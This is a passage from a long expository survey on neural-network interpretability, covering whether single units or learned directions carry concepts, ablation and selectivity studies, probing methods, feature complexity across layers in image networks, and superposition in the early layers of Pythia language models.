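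This is strong evidence that the units of conv5 are better than arbitrary directions, but arbitrary directions are a weak baseline. A random direction among 256 units gives each unit a weight of about 1/16 on average, so it mixes a little of nearly every unit. Outperforming such mixtures doesn't show that single units are better than a direction that combines two or three related units. The researchers also rotated only conv5, so the result does not extend to edge or colour units.

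How well units line up with concepts also depends on training. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs during training, conv5 had far fewer detectors, while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They guess that the rescaling lets training rotate the axes more easily.

### Describing a unit with several words

A unit with a low score may still have one clear function if no single label on the list fits it. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore combines labels with "and", "or" and "not". Its program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas contain ten concepts.

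Suppose a unit's mask covers 500 pixels and water covers 1,000, with 200 pixels in both. The IoU for "water" is 200/1,300, or 0.15. If 600 of the water pixels are blue and only 20 of those are in the mask, "water and not blue" covers 400 pixels, 180 of them in the mask. Its IoU is 180/720, or 0.25, so it describes the unit better.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, using formulas of up to ten concepts instead of single labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. This rise is not impressive in itself, because a search for higher scores will find them as formulas get longer. The content of the formulas is more informative. The single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while the long formula listed pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and scored 0.17.

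Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units at random and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. They sorted the 88 meaningful units into three groups:

- 50 units had formulas whose words belong together, such as words for towers or for things in bathrooms.
- 28 had words with no obvious connection but pictures that look alike. One of them responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, and seems to detect vertical rails.
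- 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.

Someone who read only the words would probably call the 28 units in the middle group polysemantic, which would reduce the meaningful share to 60 of 128, or 47%. But Cammarata's reinterpretation of the cat-and-car unit as a shape detector suggests that some of the 31% may each respond to a single feature that nobody has noticed. The figures are a reasonable rough estimate for one late layer, but they can't be assumed to hold for early ones.

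The formulas also describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's outputs. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that moving this threshold changes the explanations, and that low and high outputs tend to get different kinds of label. In their preliminary experiments, the network used several ranges of output in its decisions. They recommend finding a separate formula for each range of a unit's outputs. A unit can seem to have one job at its highest outputs and several at lower ones, as the curve unit with the hand-labelled photographs did.

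### Units against learned directions

Learned directions are a tougher benchmark for units than random ones. Several teams have compared units with learned directions using a test that needs no list of concepts. A participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. If people choose correctly, the pictures that strongly activate the unit have something visible in common.

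Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this test on the units of many image networks. Units were no easier to interpret in networks that were larger, had newer designs, or were trained on more data or with other methods. The study explicitly assumes that networks encode features in individual units, so it cannot show whether directions would be easier to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports large differences between networks on automatic measures of interpretability, and that training a network to produce sparser outputs improved its scores. How design affects the interpretability of units is therefore still uncertain.

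Colin and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*, directly compared 80 units from throughout a ResNet-50 with directions in the same layers' outputs. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's outputs for those photographs as sums of a few patterns. They used the pattern that was most often the strongest as the direction to compare with that unit. Participants then did the test on either the units or the directions.

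The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the checks. In all three experiments, people did better with the directions. The advantage grew with depth, so it was smallest in the early layers.

One experiment addressed a weakness in the test. If all the pictures that excite a unit show fish and all the others show dogs, a participant can choose the fish without noticing what the unit detects. The researchers therefore looked for unexciting pictures from the same categories as the exciting ones, or similar categories. Directions still had an advantage, although the researchers thought the control was only partly successful.

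They also set either the unit or the direction to zero and measured how far the network's score for its answer fell. Removing the direction usually lowered the score more, and the difference again grew with depth. The directions therefore contributed to the network's answers, as well as grouping photographs more coherently.

These results favour directions, but the comparison is slightly uneven. Colin and colleagues derived each direction from the most common pattern in a unit's own top photographs, so people were comparing a unit that may respond to several patterns with a direction chosen to represent one. They also say they measured visual coherence, which they call only a loose proxy for interpretability. The sample of 80 units is also small. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which collected judgements on 80 neurons of another image network, DINOv2, found that on a fixed budget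 it is better to test more units than to test each one more thoroughly.

Klindt and colleagues studied an early layer, the first block of a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures in ten categories. They grouped pictures that produced similar patterns of output across the layer's 256 units, and used the centre of each group as a direction. They then scored each unit and direction automatically by how similar the five pictures that activated it most were to each other. They had checked the underlying similarity measure against the answers of Zimmermann's participants, and it agreed with them moderately well on early layers (up to 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5).

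The directions scored higher than the units. The gain was largest when the researchers measured similarity by colour and smallest when they measured it by category. They also added the outputs of two units at a time. Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two units, but a good fraction scored higher, and units that already scored well gained the least from pairing. Similar comparisons using recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys also favoured directions.

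This is the most relevant comparison for early layers, but it is weaker than it sounds because the directions start with an advantage. Sorting pictures by the pattern they produce groups similar pictures together, and the index then measures how similar the top pictures are. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and directions even in untrained networks, which fits this explanation.

The index can also give low scores to units that detect the simple concepts the standard account predicts. The top pictures for a good vertical-edge unit might be a fence, a row of books and a zebra, which have different colours and textures. A direction that needs green, a fine texture and a bright sky together will have more similar top pictures, but it detects something more complicated. For a concept as simple as an edge, drawn stimuli that change one property at a time are a better test than the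 similarity of whole photographs.

In late layers, then, single units match concepts better than random directions do, but less well than learned directions. This would be expected if ReLU makes concepts more likely to align with units but does not guarantee it. Researchers who evaluate explanations increasingly avoid choosing between units and directions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), for example, uses "unit" for anything in a network that produces a single number for an input, including neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features.

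### Switching units off

A unit could be easy to name and still be useless to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, which here meant fixing a unit's output at zero. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of picture with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average output for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs has 1, and one that responds equally to every class has 0.

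Removing a unit shows how much a network depends on it, and tests on three networks found little or no evidence that selective units matter more than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also showed no sign that selective units mattered more.

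Morcos and colleagues found that networks that depended heavily on single units tended to be worse at classifying new pictures. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than those trained on correct labels as the researchers removed units. The same tendency appeared among 200 networks trained on correct labels. The researchers warn that studying highly selective units may therefore be misleading.

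Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over all classes hides large losses of accuracy in particular classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from AlexNet's conv5 layer, overall accuracy across 365 kinds of place fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

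For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will always look fairly bad, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions. In both conv5 and the last block of a ResNet-18, they rotated the layer at random, removed one rotated direction at a time, and rotated the layer back. Removing a unit generally lowered accuracy on its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, while the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

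"Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation" confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much removing it harms overall accuracy. But selectivity did predict the harm to the worst-hit class. Using a unit's scores for all the concepts in Network Dissection, a method that matches units to concepts, a simple classifier correctly predicted which of 365 classes would be worst hit 39% of the time.

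Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units in the layer that contains the aeroplane unit, the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 network. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one worsened recognition of ski resorts. The top four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
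| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units only lowered accuracy over all classes from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes gave a similar result. When Bau and colleagues removed each class's own top 20 units, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. They ranked the units on one set of images and measured the effect of removing them on another, so chance differences in the ranking cannot explain the result.

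They also studied a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area covered by trees by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls behind them. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky or trees. The researchers chose the units by their labels alone and the changes matched those labels, which is the causal evidence that Freiesleben asks for.

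Almost half of the tree area survived, though, and recognising ski resorts took about twenty units. Concepts in these late layers depend on small groups of units, and a single unit is rarely essential.

### Training without selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit it has learned to use, not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. It can also miss an important concept if several units detect it, because the others can still detect it when one is removed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training by subtracting α times the units' average selectivity from the error that training reduces. A negative α discourages selective units, and a positive α encourages them.

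Discouraging selectivity with α at −1 lowered the average selectivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy on a 200-class version of ImageNet from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level only when selectivity was reduced further, to 0.12. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal value. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting reduced it to about 25%.

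The network might have moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations of units and found that these became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. In those two layers, the information may have moved from single units to combinations.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a follow-up which found that reducing selectivity also made networks more robust to corrupted pictures, and suggests that class selectivity may be a red herring. That goes too far, at least for understanding a particular network. The bed unit shows that ordinary training produces units on which certain classes depend, even though Leavitt and Morcos show that a network trained differently can work as well without them.

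### What ablation shows about early units

Morcos and colleagues found that removing early units did more damage than removing late ones, and that most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage came from early layers. When Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty only to the first three layers, the results were similar to those for the whole network.

All of these experiments measured selectivity for classes, so they are not evidence against edge detectors. A vertical-edge unit responds to fences, doors and zebras. If its activation averages 4.2 for the class that activates it most and 4.0 for the rest, its class selectivity is 0.2/8.2, or about 0.02, however precisely it detects vertical edges. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features. A penalty on class selectivity also barely affects an edge unit, so Leavitt and Morcos's networks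 may have had ordinary edge detectors.

The negative correlation in early layers may fit the standard account. If later layers build everything from edges and colours, the most important early units should be those used to recognise every class, and these have low class selectivity. This interpretation is plausible but untested, because nobody checked whether the units whose removal hurt performance were edge detectors.

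In a 2018 study summarised by Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita measured how selectively units in convolutional networks respond to edges at particular angles. Removing strongly selective units reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. Networks with more of this selectivity also tended to classify new pictures better. Selective units therefore seem to matter for a concept as simple as the angle of an edge, but the study compared them only with other units, not with directions that combine several units.

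## Whether concepts grow more complex with depth

A layer can represent simple concepts even if none of its units does, as in the earlier example of units A and B. The claim that concepts grow more complex with depth therefore doesn't depend on whether single units are special. Researchers can test it by checking which concepts a weighted sum of each layer's outputs can detect.

### Linear probes

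The usual tool for testing this is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) describe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a classifier that predicts a label from weighted sums of one layer's outputs. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

In a plain stack of layers, each layer receives only the previous layer's outputs, so it can lose information about the picture but can't add any. It can still make a concept easier to detect. Suppose a pixel's value *x* is 0 (black), 0.5 (grey) or 1 (white), and the next layer has two units, which compute ReLU(*x* − 0.5) and ReLU(0.5 − *x*).

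| Pixel | Value | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Depth can make one concept separable while losing the information needed to separate another. A probe on the pixel's value can't separate grey from black and white, because grey lies between them. A probe on the two units can, because their sum is below 0.25 only for grey. If a later layer keeps only the sum, a probe can still separate grey but can no longer distinguish black from white.

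Alain and Bengio trained probes on a ResNet-50 to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet classes a photograph belongs to.

| Where the probe was | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input | 1% |
| After block 1 | 6% |
| After block 4 | 13% |
| After block 8 | 23% |
| After block 12 | 43% |
| After block 16 | 69% |

Probe accuracy rose at almost every one of the 16 blocks, although training only requires the classes to be separable at the end of the network. Some of the rise may have occurred because later probes had more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel's map to a single number, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The labels were mostly kinds of object and animal, so the experiment shows that complex concepts become separable gradually, but not what happens to simple ones.

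### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied probes to concepts of any kind, including colours and textures. For a concept such as stripes, they found the flat surface that best separates a layer's outputs for pictures of the concept from its outputs for random pictures. The concept activation vector, *v*, has a length of 1 and is perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards the concept's examples.

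The method also tests whether the concept affects the network's answer. For a picture of a zebra, Kim and colleagues calculate how quickly the network's zebra score, *h*, changes as the layer's outputs move along *v*. This rate is the sensitivity score, *S* = ∇*h* · *v*, where ∇*h* lists how quickly *h* changes with each unit's output.

With units A and B, the line A + B = 2 separates patches with an edge from patches without one, and the direction for edges is perpendicular to that line, (0.71, 0.71). If the network's score for "fence" rises by 3 when A rises by 1, and by 2 when B rises by 1, the score's sensitivity to edges is 3 × 0.71 + 2 × 0.71, or about 3.5. The direction for red is (0.71, −0.71), so the sensitivity to red is about 0.7.

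In a real network the sensitivity varies from picture to picture, so Kim and colleagues score a concept by the share of a class's pictures for which it is positive. Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even if the concept is meaningless. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from one half. This check removed a result in which dots seemed to matter for recognising zebras.

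Kim and colleagues applied the method to InceptionV1 and a later version, Inception V3, and tested the probes on pictures held back from training. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for more complex concepts, such as objects and people, rose with depth. They take this to confirm that lower layers detect simple features and higher layers combine them. The rise for objects fits that account, but colours also remain separable in late layers, so the later layers add complex concepts while keeping the simple ones.

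Results for texture and shape are less consistent. If layers progress from small patterns to whole outlines, texture should be easy to detect early and shape only late. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, found that a convolutional network encodes shape largely in its last few layers. However, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports probes on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. In AlexNet, shape was easier to detect than texture throughout the convolutional layers (77.9% against 65.6%). In a ResNet-50, texture was easier to detect just before the final pooling step (80.9% against 66.2%). Which of the two is easier to detect therefore depends on the network, though shape became harder to detect in the last stages of both.

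A probe may find a concept that is separable in a layer but has no effect on the network's answer, which is why the sensitivity score is useful. Räz points out that linear methods also miss information that a layer holds in a nonlinear form.

A probe's accuracy also means little without a baseline. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, trained a network to choose chess moves and concluded that a linear probe could detect from its units whether White was ahead in material. The probe was right 77% of the time, but White was ahead on 76% of the boards, so always answering "yes" would have been right almost as often. Non-linear probes reached 81%.

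### Moving layers from one network to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested whether layers trained on one task are general, meaning also useful for another. They randomly divided ImageNet's classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network does as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general.

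The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying the third as well reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven layers reduced it more. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy also fell, most of all with four or five copied layers, so some of the loss wasn't caused by the change of task. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new later layers couldn't relearn how to work with the copied ones. This problem nearly disappeared with six or seven copied layers, so most of the loss there came from features specific to A.

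The loss also depended on how different the tasks were. It reached about 8 percentage points by the last transferred layer when the halves were random, and about 25 when one half contained man-made things and the other natural things.

This is good evidence that the first two layers of that network were general, but a general feature need not be simple. A detector for the exact yellow of a school bus is simple and helps with few classes, while a face detector is complex and could help with many. Both halves of the experiment also used photographs from the same collection, and copying whole layers can't show what any single unit does.

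*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018) has the same problem. It reports that the images that most strongly activate an early unit of VGG-16 come from many classes, while those that most strongly activate a late unit come from few. An edge detector would respond to images from many classes, but so would a unit with no clear function.

More recent networks lose less accuracy. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari et al., 2025) repeated the split between man-made and natural things with a ResNet-50, which kept 92.5% of its original accuracy with all 49 of its convolutional layers copied and frozen. Smaller ResNets kept less, and the smallest was close to the 2014 network. If late layers necessarily became specialised, one would expect the deeper and more accurate networks to show it more strongly.

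They also reversed the experiment in a ResNet-18, freezing the late layers and retraining the early ones. By the original reasoning, the results would mean that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised. This suggests that transfer performance partly depends on how easily the retrained layers adapt, so it is only an indirect guide to what a layer represents.

### Measuring a feature's complexity

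Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured complexity more directly. They extracted 10,000 directions from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, about five for every unit, and called each one a feature. They then used linear probes to find how well each earlier layer could predict the feature's value. The complexity of a feature *z* is

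*K* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *I*ₗ

where *n* is the number of layers and *I*ₗ is the amount of information about *z* that a linear probe can extract from layer *l*. Ordinary measures of information would not work here. Encrypting a photograph preserves all its information, for instance, but makes it useless to a linear probe. With invented values for a four-layer network, *K* works like this:

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | *K* |
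|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Insect legs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Fel and colleagues sorted the real features into 150 groups and examined 30 of them. The simple groups included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people had medium complexity. The most complex groups were whiskers and insect legs, and ears and curves also scored high.

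Simple features appear early by definition, because *K* counts a feature as simple if a probe can find it early. The empirical finding is that most early features are also ones that a person would call simple. Curves are an awkward exception, since InceptionV1 has curve detectors in its fourth and fifth layers. This may be because all of Fel and colleagues' features come from near the end of the network. A "curve" feature there may respond to curved parts of particular objects, which would be harder to predict from early layers than a curve at a given angle.

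The measure also assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to find. If a layer holds the feature in a form that only later layers can use, *K* will be too high.

### How simple features reach the late layers

A ResNet has residual connections, so each block adds to its input instead of replacing it: *f*ₗ₊₁ = *f*ₗ + *g*(*f*ₗ). If an early block uses one direction to encode that a picture is mostly blue, and later blocks add nothing in that direction, the value stays the same through the final block.

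Fel and colleagues compared the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features with the outputs of two paths at each block, one that carries the input past the block and one that computes something new. After about the third block, the path around the block carried nearly all the information for simple features, while both paths contributed gradually to complex features throughout the network.

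This would explain why Kim and colleagues' method can find simple concepts late in a network with residual connections. It can't be the whole explanation, because colours also remain separable in InceptionV1, which has no residual connections and must preserve colour by other means. In both kinds of network, late layers contain both simple and complex concepts. The standard account is right about when complex concepts first appear, but wrong if it means that each layer represents concepts of only one level of complexity.

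Fel and colleagues also followed the features through training. Complex features generally became detectable later than simple ones, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Among the 1% of features that contributed most to the network's answers, average complexity fell during training, so probes could find these features in earlier layers. The content of early layers is therefore at least partly learned.

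### What an untrained network already has

The design of a convolutional network also matters. Each neuron in the early layers receives input from only a small window, which keeps the features it responds to simple even when the weights are random. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps separate the effect of training from that of design.

In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. Random weighted sums followed by a non-linearity can therefore make even fairly complex concepts more separable.

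Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested simpler concepts with artificial pictures that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. They probed the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. Colour was perfectly separable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and in ResNet-50. Shape was less separable and texture the least, but probes identified both more accurately than guessing would. In another set of pictures, small copies of one letter formed a large version of another. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

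So finding colour in a layer with a probe is not evidence that the network learned to represent colour. But training did affect what probes could detect. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to classify shapes, shape became easier to detect, while colour and texture became harder to detect but stayed above chance. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier to detect before training. The network's design thus influences which features it learns, as well as which are detectable before training.

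Random early layers do much worse when the rest of a deep network has to learn from their output. Yosinski and colleagues froze the first layers of their network at random values and trained the rest on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. The random layers probably still carried useful information, since a probe can find a good deal in such layers, but the later layers couldn't learn to use it. Yosinski and colleagues warn that other training settings might have worked better, since the network with three random layers failed to learn at all.

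### Replacing the filters with eight fixed ones

If learned early filters are better than random ones, how much of their form has to be learned? This is easier to study in some modern designs, such as ConvNeXt, which separate two operations that an ordinary convolutional layer combines. Spatial filters first process each channel separately, and another set of weights then mixes the channels at each position.

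Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, searched for a small set of spatial filters that could replace all those in a trained network, and found eight, each seven pixels wide. Four compare neighbouring positions, two detect smoothed changes across or down the map, one detects spots, and one blurs slightly. They replaced each of the 49,632 filters in their largest network with the closest of the eight, after rescaling it and adding a constant. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. With eight random filters, it fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing.

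They then trained new networks with the eight filters frozen at every depth, training only the biases and the other weights. The smaller of two ConvNeXt V2 versions reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 79.7% with ordinary training, and the larger reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5%.

Each network therefore doesn't have to learn these spatial filters from scratch, and the filters closely resemble the edge and spot detectors that engineers designed long before deep learning. The comparison with random filters is less informative than it looks, because Babaiee and colleagues put the random filters into already trained networks, whose other weights had adapted to different filters.

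The same simple filters work at every depth. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* reports that shuffling ConvNeXt's spatial filters between layers only lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 86.2%, and that the filters transferred from man-made to natural things with no loss of accuracy. Late layers can still represent more complex things than early ones, because what a filter detects depends on the map it slides over. A filter that compares left with right detects an edge on a map of brightness, but the side of a dog's head on a map of where dog heads are.

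The growth in complexity must then come largely from the weights that mix channels, and these did not transfer well. When Babaiee and colleagues trained a network on photographs of food, froze only its mixing weights and retrained the rest on the same photographs, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. This drop on identical data suggests that the layers had adapted to each other, so the poor transfer doesn't show that the mixing weights are specialised.

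### Vision transformers

Vision transformers offer a better test of whether early layers are simple only because their windows are small. Attention lets even the first layer combine information from anywhere in the picture, so if small windows are the only cause, the simplicity should disappear in these models.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) examined four such networks with the same 12-layer design but different training. One learned from labelled pictures, one from pictures with captions, one by filling in missing parts of pictures, and one, DINOv2, from unlabelled pictures by another method. The researchers studied 768 units in each layer. For each unit, software took the pictures that activated it most and chose the best-fitting label from 20,000 common English words. The researchers kept only labels that fitted better than the layer's average, which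 left somewhat over 300 units per layer.

In all four networks, colours were the largest category in the first layer and were almost absent by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. A ResNet-50 showed much the same sequence. The early layers also had fewer distinct labels, because many units shared the same one. For example, 19 first-layer units in the network trained on labelled pictures had the label "green".

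As a second check, the researchers used a program trained on human judgements to rate how visually complex each unit's top five pictures were. The average rating rose steadily with depth in three of the networks. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last.

This is good evidence that small windows are not the only reason early layers detect simple concepts. It doesn't show that the simplicity is entirely learned, because a first layer that takes input from the whole picture still performs only one layer of computation. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need the non-linearities that more layers provide. A single weighted sum can compute the average colour of an area of any size, but detecting a dog takes many steps.

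The method may also undercount shape detectors in the early layers, because its labels are single English words, which are poorly suited to describing an edge at a particular angle. A separate study from 2025 found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, as directions rather than individual units. The method also keeps only labels that fit better than the layer's average. This retains a similar number of units in every layer, so the results can't show whether early units are easier to interpret than late ones.

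The disappearance of colour labels can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that colour remains separable throughout a network, because the two studies differed in what they measured as well as in design. Even if hardly any units in the last layer respond mainly to colour, a weighted sum of that layer's units may still detect colour accurately.

The pattern also depends on the task. When Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of the transformers to classify blood cells, for which colour and shape matter most, the share of units with colour and texture labels rose and the share with object, animal and plant labels fell. Late layers therefore seem to represent complex concepts partly because the usual tasks require them. All the transformers in the study had been trained, so a useful next step would be to label the units of an untrained one and see whether most of those in its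 first layer also get colour labels.

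## Whether the early neurons of language models follow the pattern

In image networks, the early units are the easiest to interpret. Elhage and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that polysemantic units became more common with depth in InceptionV1, but that in transformer language models they had often found neurons in the first feed-forward layer to be extremely polysemantic. The two kinds of network therefore seem to differ most in the early layers, where the standard account works best for images.

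Elhage and colleagues explained both observations by how rare the concepts are, since their toy model predicts that rare concepts will share units. In photographs, a particular breed of dog is rarer than an edge. In text, the first layer may have to separate different uses of the same token, such as the English verb "die" and the German article "die", and each of these uses is rare. Elhage and colleagues were describing their experience with such neurons rather than reporting a count. Other researchers soon measured the early layers more carefully.

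### Far more phrases than neurons

A window a few pixels wide can hold only a limited number of useful patterns. A language model instead starts from tokens, which already have meanings but often split text in unhelpful places. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out that "social security" is two tokens, although the phrase means something different from either word alone. "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard". Earlier researchers had suggested that the first layers of a language model mainly join such tokens back into words and phrases.

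A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Most never occur, but a model with a few thousand neurons per layer still has too few for each common phrase to have its own.

Phrases are also unusually well suited to sharing neurons. In the earlier toy example, two units stored three features without error as long as only one was present at a time. Pairs of tokens always meet this condition, because only one pair can end at any given position.

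### Finding "social security"

An ordinary linear probe can draw on every neuron in a layer, so it can't show whether a concept has its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which can draw on only *k* neurons. They tested more than 100 features, from capital letters to people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For one feature and one layer, the procedure is roughly as follows:

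1. Collect tokens that have the feature and tokens that don't, and record every neuron's output for each.
2. Keep the neurons whose average output differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a probe on these neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, and retrain, until only *k* remain.
4. Test the probe on new text.

The researchers scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). If a probe detects 90 of 100 true cases and gives 30 false alarms, its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its recall is 0.9. Its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9), or about 0.82.

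They chose 21 compound phrases, including "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they looked for neurons that fire when the two words occur together but not when either is paired with a different word. They found many individual neurons that did this almost perfectly. They could have reported a neuron for "prime factors" from this result alone, but they investigated further.

They then recorded the same neurons on much more text and found that each responds to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in the second layer of the smallest model fires for "prime factors" and for the fragment "International Coven". When they searched ten billion tokens for the strongest examples, 16 of the top 20 were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who saw only those examples would have missed nearly everything the neuron responds to.

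One can still easily detect "social security" by adding up the activations of three of these neurons. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| social media | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| national security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
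| side effects | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| trust fund | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron can isolate that phrase, but a threshold of 7 on the sum of the three neurons' responses can. The method depends on there being few other phrases that more than one of the neurons responds to strongly. If "side effects" strongly excited two of them, the sum for that phrase could exceed 9.

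This is better evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together than the missing curve detectors of InceptionV1, because curves at neighbouring angles are related and these phrases aren't. But the researchers chose the three neurons and added them up themselves, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing gives limited insight into causes. As with the car circuit, nobody has yet shown that later neurons use the sum.

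### Large weights and negative biases

The study's evidence about whole layers comes from the weights. Suppose a layer's input represents *n* phrases by directions of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle. A neuron should output 1 for its own phrase and 0 for the phrases on either side. If its weights point in its own phrase's direction and have length *w*, and its bias is *b*, then

*w* + *b* = 1 and *w* cos(360°/*n*) + *b* = 0,

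which gives *w* = 1/(1 − cos(360°/*n*)) and *b* = 1 − *w*.

| Phrases on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 60° | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 36° | 5.2 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 507 | −506 |

The more phrases share the two dimensions, the more the neuron has to magnify small differences and then subtract nearly everything. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar idealised construction to predict that layers with a lot of superposition would have large input weights and large negative biases. They multiplied the two for each neuron in all seven models and found that the early layers differed strikingly from the rest. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use substantially more superposition than later ones.

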